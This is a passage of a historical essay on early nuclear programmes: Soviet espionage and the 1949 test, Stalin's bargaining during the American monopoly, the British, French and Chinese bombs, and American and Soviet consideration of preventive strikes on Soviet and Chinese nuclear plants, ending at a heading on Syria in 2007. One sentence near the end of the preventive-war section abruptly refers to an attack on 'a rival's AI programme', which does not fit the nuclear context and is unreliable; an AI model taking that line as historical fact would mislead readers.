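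Russian scientists and former intelligence officers have argued bitterly over who deserves credit for the Soviet bomb. According to Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*, the project's leaders decided in 1946 to copy the American designs as closely as possible, which let them develop the bomb and build the laboratories at the same time. The three insist that Soviet scientists still had to verify everything by experiment and theory. Goncharov is not a neutral witness, since he spent his career at the Sarov laboratory, but the claim is plausible because anyone working for Beria had good reason to check a stolen blueprint before relying on it.

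Stolen designs also could not solve the industrial problems. The first Soviet plutonium production reactor had to shut down for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the spies, but more slowly.

### Late for Moscow, early for Washington

The original Soviet schedule was far too optimistic. *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946) set a deadline of 1 January 1948 for testing the first plutonium bomb, but the test took place twenty months late, at the end of August 1949.

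American intelligence had expected the Soviet test much later still. In 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date and mid-1950 was only remotely possible. Its analysts repeated the 1953 estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test. Burr blames tight Soviet security and the inattention of the analysts, who ignored what the agency's own agents had learned about East Germany producing calcium for refining uranium. The CIA's director told Congress that the estimate had been wrong by only a few months, which was true only of the mid-1950 date.

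Houghton points out that the same intelligence services had judged Germany correctly by the end of 1944. McDonnell, a contributor to *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies*, attributes the difference mostly to access. The Americans became sure about Germany only by invading it and questioning its scientists, which they could not do in the Soviet Union. They had overestimated the German programme until then, and they underestimated the Soviet one by almost four years.

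Washington discovered the Soviet test when an air force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska on 3 September 1949 picked up radioactive dust on its filters. Moscow had hoped to keep the test secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up their own work. When Truman announced it on 23 September, the Soviet government tried to suggest that it had had the bomb since 1947.

### Bargaining without a bomb

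During the American monopoly, Stalin followed a diplomatic policy of what he called "tenacity and steadfastness". He expected the Americans to use the bomb to extract concessions and believed that if he gave way once, they would do it again. At the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945, American officials hoped the Soviet side would be more pliable, but it was more stubborn. Stalin later accused his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, of being too soft on the West. In 1946 he told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

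He also prepared his armed forces for an American atomic attack by strengthening air defences and reorganising the ground and air forces for large-scale offensives. If war came, the Soviet army could advance into western Europe. A committee of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The emergency war plan that the chiefs approved in December assumed that the western allies would be too weak to hold western Europe and would have to fight their way back, much as they had in 1944. The little evidence that survives suggests that Soviet planners envisaged a similar war.

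Stalin thus had a partial substitute for nuclear retaliation. He could not destroy American cities, but he could make a war so long and destructive that the United States had little reason to start one. This worked only while the American arsenal was small and its bombs had limited power. A later study at the Soviet weapons laboratory concluded that the United States could not have won a war even with the thousand or so bombs it had in 1953, but that by 1957 its thermonuclear weapons could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert.

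Stalin was tough but careful. He thought another world war was likely in twenty or thirty years, as Germany and Japan recovered, and he invested in rockets, radar and jet engines to prepare for it. He did not expect an American attack in the late 1940s and did not want to provoke one. Holloway concludes that the bomb made the Soviet Union more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise, because compromise might look like fear.

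### Berlin, 1948

The Berlin crisis was the best test of how much leverage the monopoly gave. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and canal routes to the western sectors of Berlin, deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The western garrisons could not have held out against the surrounding Soviet army. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air, and in July Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe. B-29s had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without driving the western powers out.

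The monopoly did not deter Stalin from starting the blockade, which lasted another ten months after the bombers arrived. At most, the bomb may have discouraged him from shooting down the supply planes or seizing the city. That would have mattered a great deal, but he had other reasons to avoid a war so soon after the last one. The success of the airlift is enough to explain why he ended the blockade.

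In the later crises over Berlin, Nikita Khrushchev threatened the western position in the city in 1958 and again in 1961, when both sides had hydrogen bombs. Eisenhower and Kennedy stood firm, and Khrushchev did not carry out his threats. The crises ended in much the same way with and without a monopoly, which suggests that the monopoly itself added little. The comparison is imperfect because the United States still had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. In both periods, the side trying to change the situation would have had to risk a general war, and it chose not to.

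Stalin's pressure also worked against him by helping to bring about the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. The bomb gave the Americans the confidence to commit to defending western Europe.

Historians disagree about whether getting the bomb made Stalin bolder. Burr thinks it encouraged him to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Holloway gives more weight to the communist victory in China, and the timing supports his view. Almost four weeks after the Soviet test, the Soviet leadership told the North Koreans not to attack. Stalin changed his mind in January 1950, when he had enough plutonium for only about three bombs.

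### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test pushed the United States towards a far more powerful weapon. A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary atomic explosion to ignite fusion fuel, and the largest the Americans tested in 1954 was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The government's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds. Its supporters replied that the Soviet Union had already surprised everyone once and might now be ahead. Truman sided with the supporters and announced his decision on 31 January 1950.

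Fuchs confessed in London four days before Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, the confession came too late to affect that decision, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that the case influenced a second directive on the bomb later that year.

Soviet physicists had been studying hydrogen bomb designs since 1948 and recommended going ahead in the summer of 1949, but Beria was preoccupied with the first atomic test and did nothing. When Truman's announcement appeared in the American papers, Beria asked for draft decrees at once, and Stalin signed them before the end of February. Beria admitted in his covering letter that the weapon would be difficult and very expensive, but he argued that the Soviet Union needed it because the enemy would have it.

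The announcement probably hastened a Soviet programme that would have come anyway, given how much work the physicists had already done. The Americans knew less about their rival when they acted, as they had no information about Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb until the first Soviet test in 1953.

| Date | Country | Test | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first full hydrogen bomb design | 10 megatons |
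| August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Layer cake", an intermediate design | about 400 kilotons |
| March 1954 | United States | "Bravo" | 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First full hydrogen bomb design | 1.6 megatons |

Espionage was much less useful this time, and some of it may have done harm. Fuchs had described an early American design that did not work. The physicist Hans Bethe argued in 1952 that it could only have led Soviet scientists to the same failure, and documents from Soviet archives later supported him. One Soviet team persisted with the design until early 1954. The layer cake, which did work, was Andrei Sakharov's own idea. Fuchs had also passed on a principle that later proved essential to the successful American design, but Soviet scientists did not see its importance at the time, and the Americans did not see it until 1951.

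Holloway wrote in 1996 that the Mike test made the Soviet effort more urgent, but documents released by 2018 showed that Soviet officials had not known how powerful Mike was and were not sure it had been a thermonuclear explosion. The Bravo test seems to have mattered more, because Soviet aircraft collected debris from that series of tests. Soviet designers worked out their own version of the successful American design within months.

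The Soviet Union caught up with the United States in technology but not in numbers. In 1950 the United States had 369 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had only a few. By 1962 the Americans had more than 27,000, about eight times the Soviet total of roughly 3,300. The United States also had bases near the Soviet Union, which had none near the United States.

### Allies that built their own

The American monopoly worried allies as well as enemies. Britain had set aside its own project in 1943 to join the Manhattan Project as a junior partner. After the war the United States ended the partnership, and in 1946 Congress wrote that decision into law in the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb.

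According to Holloway, the British feared having to face an enemy alone again, as they almost had in 1940, and worried that the United States, which was less exposed to attack, might start a war rashly. Their own bomb might deter the Soviet Union and give them some influence in Washington. The worry about American rashness surfaced in November 1950, when Truman gave reporters the impression that General MacArthur could decide to use the bomb in Korea. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington for reassurance.

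Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress amended the law to allow close nuclear cooperation with countries that had already made "substantial progress" on their own. Harold Macmillan, then prime minister, called the resulting agreements "the great prize". The American refusal to share nuclear knowledge had delayed Britain and added to its costs, and it ended only after Britain had worked out most of that knowledge itself.

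France moved more gradually. In 1952 its government decided to build two reactors suited to making plutonium, and in December 1954 it decided to build a bomb. A few months earlier, French forces had been defeated at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. The Eisenhower administration had discussed using nuclear weapons to relieve the garrison but did not intervene. In 1956 France and Britain had to abandon their invasion of Egypt, largely because of American opposition and financial pressure. In April 1958 Félix Gaillard, one of the last prime ministers of the Fourth Republic, ordered a nuclear test, and Charles de Gaulle confirmed the order when he came to power that June.

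France built a bomb mainly to have a say in decisions that could determine whether it survived. In September 1958, de Gaulle proposed that France, Britain and the United States jointly decide questions of global security and draw up strategic plans. Eisenhower offered regular consultations, which de Gaulle thought inadequate. France tested its bomb in February 1960 and left NATO's military command six years later. Britain and France both built bombs despite American protection, because that protection left the final decision in Washington.

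### China

China faced American nuclear threats more often than any other state without the bomb. When its leaders debated whether to enter the Korean War in 1950, opponents feared that the United States would use atomic weapons. Supporters answered that China's alliance with the Soviet Union, which now had the bomb, would prevent such an attack. In 1953 the Eisenhower administration hinted that it might use nuclear weapons to end the war. The administration made further threats in March 1955 and August 1958, after China shelled islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. Holloway does not think these threats were bluffs.

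Mao Zedong publicly dismissed the atomic bomb as a paper tiger, much as Stalin had talked about weak nerves, but like Stalin he decided to get one. The Chinese leadership took the decision in January 1955. Its likely causes were the Korean War, the crisis over the islands, which was already under way, and the defence treaty that the United States had signed with Taiwan in December 1954. The open threats of March 1955 came too late to cause the decision, though they must have strengthened it. Mao told colleagues in 1956 that China needed the bomb if it did not want others to bully it.

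China first sought help from its ally, the Soviet Union, which agreed in 1957 to supply a sample bomb and technical data. Khrushchev went back on the promise in 1959 because he wanted better relations with the United States and had come to distrust Mao's willingness to take risks. Soviet experts left the following year. Chinese engineers named the project "596" after the date of the Soviet refusal, June 1959, and kept working through a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

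American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme but did not, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. It promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first. It did not deploy missiles that could reach most of the United States until the early 1980s.

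## Preventive wars that were considered and not fought: the Soviet Union and China as targets

American officials discussed using force to stop first the Soviet Union and later China from building nuclear weapons, and in 1969 Soviet officials threatened to attack China's nuclear plants. Neither government attacked. In all three cases the state considering an attack was the stronger nuclear power, so the cases mainly show how a leading state behaves when a rival is catching up.

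### Americans who wanted war with the Soviet Union

In January 1946 General Groves wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would let only firm allies have atomic weapons, and would destroy any other country's ability to make them before that country became a threat. Air force officers often reached a similar conclusion from the theory of air power. They believed most bombers would get through, so the only real defence was to strike first and destroy the enemy's aircraft on the ground.

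*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) follows this idea through the armed services. General Orvil Anderson was the main author of an official report on the air war against Japan, in which he argued that an enemy commits an act of war simply by building a force intended to destroy the United States. In 1950, while running the Air War College, he recommended war with the Soviet Union in an interview. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, removed him from the college.

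A board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini made a more formal proposal in December 1947. The board, led by MIT president Karl Compton, wanted the United States to redefine aggression so that it could strike before an enemy did significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the board's report to Truman with the paragraphs on this proposal in brackets and told him that the decision was political. He did not adopt the proposal.

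The board mostly wanted to pre-empt a surprise attack, though Gentile treats all of this as preventive war. Anderson's argument was clearly preventive, since a state may build a force many years before it intends to use it.

The navy secretary, Francis Matthews, went further in public than anyone else in Truman's administration. In a speech in Boston in August 1950, two months into the Korean War, he said Americans should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech, and a week later Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. The following year Truman sent Matthews to Ireland as ambassador. Matthews and Anderson spoke out a year after the Soviet test. By then war could no longer preserve the American monopoly and could only stop the Soviet arsenal from growing.

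### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

The best-known civilian associated with the idea was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later became a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued that the United States should use its monopoly to set up an international authority to control atomic weapons, and threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused to join. He thought Stalin would probably give in.

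People still argue about whether Bertrand Russell's position amounted to advocating preventive war. In November 1948 newspapers reported a talk he gave at Westminster School in London as a call to fight before the Soviet Union had the bomb, and he protested. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported preventive war a Communist invention. In 1959 he told a BBC interviewer that the story was true, and that nobody can threaten war without being prepared to carry out the threat.

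Russell's defenders reply that he proposed a threat, expected it to work, and never wanted an unprovoked attack. His critics cite a letter of May 1948 in which he accepted that a war would devastate western Europe but still thought it worth fighting. His position differed from that of Anderson, who would have attacked without an ultimatum. But if Stalin had refused Russell's ultimatum, carrying out the threat would have meant preventive war. Stalin's determination never to yield to atomic pressure suggests he would have refused.

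### What an attack could have achieved

For most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States had too few bombs to win a war with them. The American numbers below are official, and the Soviet ones are outside estimates.

| Year | American weapons | Soviet weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
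| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |

Unofficial estimates of the American stockpile are somewhat higher, including the figure of 369 often given for 1950.

The bombs were also hard to deliver. Strategic Air Command, which would have dropped them, had only 22 suitable aircraft in 1947, according to *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026). The civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the bombs and told the military very little about them. Planners assumed in Broiler, a 1947 war plan, that at least 100 bombs would be available, but by June 1948 there were only about 50. The plan was to drop 34 bombs on 24 Soviet cities, including seven on Moscow, and to repeat the attack if necessary. Some crews would have flown one-way missions because their B-29s could not carry enough fuel to return.

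Many crews might not have found their targets. The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949, so the air force relied heavily on interviews with former soldiers who had fought there.

A committee reported in May 1949 that attacks on seventy cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. It expected the bombs to destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry and kill as many as 2.7 million people, but warned that they might unite the population behind the government. The Soviet army would still have been free to advance, so a preventive war would probably have begun with the loss of western Europe, the region the United States most wanted to protect.

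A smaller raid on the Soviet atomic plants alone was hardly possible either, because American intelligence knew so little about the programme.

### NSC-68

After the Soviet test, Truman ordered a review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, the State Department's director of policy planning, led the work, and Truman received the resulting paper, NSC-68, in April 1950. NSC-68 predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 200 bombs by mid-1954, enough for a devastating surprise attack. This forecast could have been used to argue for attacking first, and the paper considered war as one of four possible courses.

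NSC 68, a US policy paper from 1950, rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union mainly because it would not work. It argued that atomic attacks alone would not make the Soviet government give in, and that Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia. The long war that followed would ruin western Europe. It also argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, and that even victory would not settle the contest between the two political systems. However, it left room for pre-emption, calling for American forces to strike first, if they could, when the Soviet Union was about to attack.

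Trachtenberg (1999) points out in *Making Grand Strategy* that the strategy was not defensive, even though it rejected preventive war. Nitze wanted a military advantage large enough for the United States to push Soviet power back without fighting, and he accepted that seeking this would raise the risk of general war. The chapter *NSC-68* in *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, gives more weight to a passage that makes coexistence "on tolerable terms" an immediate aim. The document contains both aims, and the second may have depended on the first, since Nitze thought only American strength would make Moscow accept coexistence.

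Trachtenberg argues that the government never carried out the aggressive part of the strategy. The rearmament that began in late 1950 took two years to shift the military balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office.

### Eisenhower's choice

Eisenhower had as good an opportunity for preventive war as any president. When he took office in 1953, the United States had roughly ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, a superiority that Truman had lacked. The Soviet Union could not yet do great damage to American cities.

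President Eisenhower considered preventive war against the Soviet Union. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of an endless arms race might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. If so, Americans would have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best available moment. In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious danger. The army chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this went against the country's principles.

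Eisenhower decided against preventive war. He told senior officers in June 1954 that victory would leave them with a ruined territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok, without government or communications, and asked what they would do with it. In August he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war, and by the end of the year his administration had formally rejected it.

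Two other beliefs supported Eisenhower's decision. He was convinced, as Holloway explains, that Soviet leaders did not want war because it would endanger their hold on power. A report on the first American hydrogen bomb test had also shaken him, and at the 1955 Geneva summit he warned the Soviet delegation that any country using such weapons "genuinely risked destroying itself".

### How close the United States came

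Around 1990, historians looked more seriously at preventive war, which had long been regarded as a fringe idea. History News Network's *The Immorality of Preventive War* recalls its Cold War supporters as "a crowd of loonies". Trachtenberg, one of the historians who examined it, had assumed that few officials thought in terms of preventive war, but he changed his mind after reading the documents. Buhite and Hamel's *War for Peace* (1990) covered the question up to 1955.

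In Jervis, Betts and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (2012), a set of reviews of Trachtenberg's later essays, Richard Betts praises him for admitting this but thinks he makes too little of the difference between prevention and pre-emption. Robert Jervis doubts that leaders are as consistent as Trachtenberg's method requires, because they often improvise and follow contradictory policies.

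Much of the American evidence concerns striking an enemy who is preparing to attack, rather than preventive war, and Eisenhower's letter to Dulles may have been a passing thought. Even so, generals, a navy secretary and a president all raised the possibility of war, which suggests that people other than cranks took it seriously. But there is no evidence that either Truman or Eisenhower ordered the armed forces to prepare for a preventive attack. The war plans described how to fight a war that the Soviet Union had started.

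### Kennedy and the Chinese plants

The Chinese programme was a much easier target. In the early 1960s it consisted of a few large plants, and China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. According to one of his advisers, Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be the worst event of the decade.

Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to show that US officials went well beyond talking about an attack on China's nuclear plants. William Foster, who ran Kennedy's arms control agency, remembered the president wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy them. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, nevertheless later dismissed such conversations as "talk, not serious planning or real intent".

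Some early ideas did not involve force. In September 1961 George McGhee, then the State Department's head of policy planning, proposed encouraging India to test a bomb before China did, so that the Chinese test would have less effect on Asian opinion. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, rejected the idea and called helping another country get nuclear weapons "a jungle path from which I see no exit".

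By early 1963 Kennedy wanted to know how to stop the programme. In April the Joint Chiefs listed ways of putting pressure on China, including:

- sabotage or invasion by forces from Taiwan, where the Nationalist government had fled after losing the Chinese civil war
- a naval blockade
- a South Korean invasion of North Korea
- conventional air attacks on the nuclear plants
- a tactical nuclear weapon on a selected target

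General Curtis LeMay, a famous advocate of bombing, signed the covering letter, yet he called the open use of force "unrealistic". He warned that China might retaliate, the war might spread, and a promise to stop testing might not last if the United States extracted it by force. He thought air strikes were much more likely to succeed if the Soviet Union cooperated.

In July the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan for a conventional attack, and they completed one in December. The plan required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, had visited Washington in September and proposed sending commandos. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba by American-backed exiles in 1961. The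 two sides still set up a group to study the idea.

### The approach to Moscow

Kennedy's preferred partner was the Soviet Union, which had fallen out with China. He had raised the Chinese programme with Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, without success. Bundy raised it with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963. Dobrynin would not discuss it and complained about an American plan to give West Germany a part in a NATO nuclear force.

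The most important attempt came that July, when Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests. Kennedy told him to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme himself or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind. Only five weeks earlier, as Bacevich notes in *Tailors to the Emperor*, Kennedy had publicly declared that the United States "will never start a war".

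Khrushchev was not interested. He told Harriman that the bomb would make China more restrained, because countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. He was quarrelling with China over the leadership of world communism, and a leak about joint action with the Americans would have badly damaged his position.

### The case against an attack

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, produced the most careful analysis. In 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. The United States could destroy China, while China could not reach the United States, so Chinese leaders would use nuclear weapons first only if their own territory was under serious attack. He expected the bomb to bring them some political influence, which Washington could offset by reassuring its allies.

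In April 1964 Johnson examined the option of attacking China's nuclear plants. Destroying them would remove India's most immediate reason to build a bomb and might discourage Japan as well. But the United States might not know where all the plants were, and China might hit back at Taiwan or at American bases. Even a successful attack would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defences. Johnson thought a covert raid from Taiwan was the most politically feasible of the violent options. A team of 100 men could have badly damaged one plant, but the operation would have had to hit several plants at nearly the same time.

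*How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) gives Johnson's work a great deal of credit. His work certainly influenced Rusk, and one White House official thought it reduced the incentive to attack. But Bundy remained interested in force and complained that a summary of Johnson's views made the problem look too harmless. Lyndon Johnson, who became president in November 1963, received a short version, but there is no proof that he saw the full study of an attack. He also had his own reasons for caution, since he was running for election as the candidate of peace and wanted to keep China out of the Vietnam War.

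On 15 September 1964, on his advisers' recommendation, the president ruled out an "unprovoked" American attack but agreed to ask Moscow once more about joint action. Ten days later, Bundy met Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance for either of their countries. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

### What the raid would have missed

The test showed how little Washington had understood about its target. Intelligence analysts had assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they thought they had found the reactor that would make it at Baotou, but the Baotou plant processed uranium. The bomb's uranium came from an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson, relying on the same intelligence, had described as "possibly incompleteable". The Lanzhou plant had produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964,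 three months before he finished his study.

A commando raid on Baotou, the site Kennedy and Chiang had discussed, would have left the most important plant, at Lanzhou, standing. An air attack on every known site would probably have included Lanzhou, but after January 1964 the Chinese might already have moved enough uranium from there to make a bomb. In late August, the CIA still thought China would not test a bomb until 1965.

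Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. China did not become more aggressive towards its neighbours after 1964, as Kennedy had feared it would, and his successors gradually improved relations with it. That outcome supports Robert Johnson's forecast, although he could not have been certain of it at the time.

### The Soviet threat to China in 1969

Khrushchev made the first Soviet nuclear threat against China on 15 September 1964, the day President Johnson decided not to attack China. Khrushchev was talking about the disputed Sino-Soviet border, where fighting broke out in March 1969. Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, an island in the Ussuri river, and killed about 30 men. Soviet forces replied with artillery and rockets. Another clash followed in August on the Xinjiang border.

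By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and had perhaps a few dozen nuclear weapons. It had no missiles that could reach Moscow, but it might have been able to hit cities in the Soviet Far East. Soviet planners could not be sure of destroying every weapon before China could use one.

There is some evidence that the Soviet Union prepared to attack China. It had greatly increased its forces near China since the mid-1960s, and in the summer of 1969 Soviet bombers reportedly practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear plants. In late August American intelligence noticed that Soviet air units in the Far East had stopped flying, which can mean that crews are preparing their aircraft for action. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to remove the Chinese threat with nuclear weapons, while other officials opposed him.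 Shevchenko did not witness these discussions himself, and the Soviet records that could settle the matter are mostly closed.

Other Soviet moves look like signals, since a government planning a surprise attack would not normally reveal it beforehand. On 18 August a Soviet embassy official in Washington, Boris Davydov, asked an American diplomat over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear plants. In September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with ties to the secret police, wrote in a London newspaper about a possible strike on the Chinese test site. But Davydov's question could have been sincere, because Kennedy had asked Moscow much the same thing in 1963.

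The American answer was discouraging. Nixon would not help the Soviet Union against China, just as Khrushchev had refused to help Kennedy against China six years earlier. Nixon had told his advisers in August that a Chinese defeat would not be in American interests, and in early September a senior State Department official warned publicly against a wider war.

The threats had an effect. On 11 September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport, and border talks began on 20 October. Chinese leaders left Beijing that month, fearing that the talks might be a cover for an attack. But China kept its nuclear weapons, and it carried out two nuclear tests in late September.

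Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists a possible Soviet attack on China in 1969 among those that governments seriously considered, but Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow was serious. Most likely, Soviet officers prepared an attack as an option while political leaders used the possibility to force China to negotiate. There is no good evidence that the leaders decided to carry it out.

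### Why nobody attacked

Fuhrmann finds that states are most likely to attack a nuclear programme when its owner is a dictatorship they have a history of violent conflict with. China met both conditions for the United States, which had fought it in Korea, and for the Soviet Union, which fought it on their border in 1969, the same year Moscow considered an attack. Stalin's Soviet Union was also a dictatorship, and many Americans expected to fight it. In all three cases the government considering an attack saw a serious threat, so it must have held back mostly because it thought attacking would do it too much harm or achieve too little.

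Military weakness is a good explanation for restraint only in the 1940s. By 1953 the United States could have devastated the Soviet Union, and ten years later it could have destroyed every Chinese nuclear plant it knew about. The Soviet Union was also far stronger than China in 1969. But in all three cases, the government considering an attack had no way to end the war after the first strike. The Soviet army could have invaded western Europe, and China had shown in Korea how long it could fight a stronger opponent. This may be why Schub's finding that very unequal power makes preventive attack more likely did not hold for China, which was much weaker than the United States but too large to occupy.

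Uncertainty also discouraged an attack. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, uncertainty can provoke an attack, but in these cases planners mostly lacked information about where to strike. Planners who may have missed a plant cannot promise that a limited raid will work, so they have to consider a larger war.

Other countries affected each decision differently. In 1950 the Soviet army could have overrun western Europe in response to an American attack. In 1963 and 1964 American officials wanted Soviet consent to a strike on China because it would have isolated China and made retaliation less likely. In 1969, when Moscow was considering its own strike on China, it seems to have wanted at least American neutrality. The weaker state benefited each time from the stronger states' distrust of each other.

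It is hard to tell how much morality mattered, because officials nearly always raised it together with practical objections. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, helped turn the discussion away from an air strike by calling it "Pearl Harbor in reverse". Yet the Kennedy administration spent much of the following year studying raids on China. Its interest in anonymous aircraft and Taiwanese commandos suggests that it worried more about looking like an aggressor than about attacking first. Still, that worry ruled out many of the plans most likely to succeed, since nobody could disguise a large American air raid.

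The belief that a nuclear-armed rival would be cautious probably had the most influence in the 1964 decision on China. If China was going to behave much as before once it had the bomb, delaying its programme by four or five years was worth very little. Eisenhower held a similar view of Soviet leaders. Nitze expected the bomb to make Moscow bolder, but he still rejected preventive war because he thought it would fail. Officials with opposite beliefs about the rival could thus reach the same decision, which suggests that the decision did not depend on any one argument.

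American leaders also kept open the option of attacking China's nuclear plants. The decision of September 1964 allowed for strikes on them if fighting broke out for some other reason. Two months later the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Joint Chiefs that China's nuclear capability was a greater long-term threat than North Vietnam, and that the Chinese plants would be worth hitting if the United States began heavy bombing of the North. President Johnson escalated the war in 1965 without attacking the plants. If he had fought China over Vietnam, most of the political objections to bombing them would have disappeared. A war over Taiwan could similarly lead to an attack on a rival's AI programme that neither government would have launched in peacetime.

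## Attacks on nuclear programmes: the cases and the statistics

The Soviet Union and China were too big to attack easily, and nobody attacked their nuclear programmes. Smaller countries had less protection. By about 2012, Fuhrmann had counted more than a dozen attacks since 1941 by one state on nuclear facilities or materials in another that had no nuclear weapons. The attacks targeted the German, Iraqi, Iranian and Syrian programmes. Since June 2025, Israel and the United States have bombed Iran's programme on a far larger scale.

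### Norway and Germany, 1942 to 1945

German reactor research depended on heavy water from a single Norwegian plant, Vemork. In November 1942 British commandos set out to destroy it, but their gliders crashed and the Germans killed the survivors. Norwegian saboteurs blew up the equipment in February 1943, but the plant was working again within months. American aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it that November, and the Germans lost another few months of production. When the Germans tried to move the remaining heavy water to Germany in February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

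The raids delayed German reactor experiments but did not prevent a German bomb, because Germany had already decided against a serious effort to build one.

The last attack of the war on a German nuclear plant was meant instead to keep the plant from the Soviet Union, and so to protect an American nuclear monopoly. In March 1945, four months before the first nuclear test, General Groves arranged for American bombers to destroy a uranium works at Oranienburg, north of Berlin. Germany was nearly beaten, but Oranienburg lay in the zone that the Soviet army was about to occupy.

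### Iran, Iraq and Israel in the 1980s

In 1977 Israel asked Iran, then ruled by the shah, whether it would join in attacking Iraq's nuclear facilities, but Iran was not interested. It changed its mind after Saddam Hussein invaded in September 1980. Within days, Iranian Phantom jets hit the Osirak reactor on their way home from another raid, but did only minor damage.

Israel destroyed Osirak the following June, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, had placed it under safeguards. The UN Security Council condemned the raid unanimously but imposed no sanctions. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that if Israel had waited, Saddam would have built several bombs and Israel "would have been lost".

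Iraq attacked Iran's unfinished nuclear power station at Bushehr in March 1984 and several more times before the Iran-Iraq War ended in 1988, despite an IAEA resolution against such attacks. Iraq was bombing Iranian industry in general, and the station, which West German companies had designed to generate electricity, was a natural target. The attacks are therefore weak evidence of how states respond to a rival's bomb.

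### Iraq, 1991 to 1998

During the 1991 Gulf War the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites, including the main research centre at Tuwaitha. It wrecked some of them, but many of its bombs missed, and it did not attack other sites because it did not know they existed or where they were. UN inspectors then discovered a programme much larger than Western governments had suspected, and they dismantled far more of it than the bombing had destroyed. Iraq had been enriching uranium with electromagnetic separators, a method the Manhattan Project had used and the United States had later dropped as inefficient, so few analysts were looking for it.

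The later attacks were partly punishments. In January 1993 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at the Zaafaraniyah plant because Iraq was obstructing inspections. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, officially to weaken its weapons of mass destruction. Only one of their targets seems to have been connected to the nuclear programme. It housed machine tools that could make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

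In 1991 Iraq also fired Scud missiles at Dimona, the centre of Israel's nuclear programme, and missed by a wide margin. Libya had wanted to attack Dimona ten years earlier in revenge for Osirak, but Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest in helping.

### Syria, 2007

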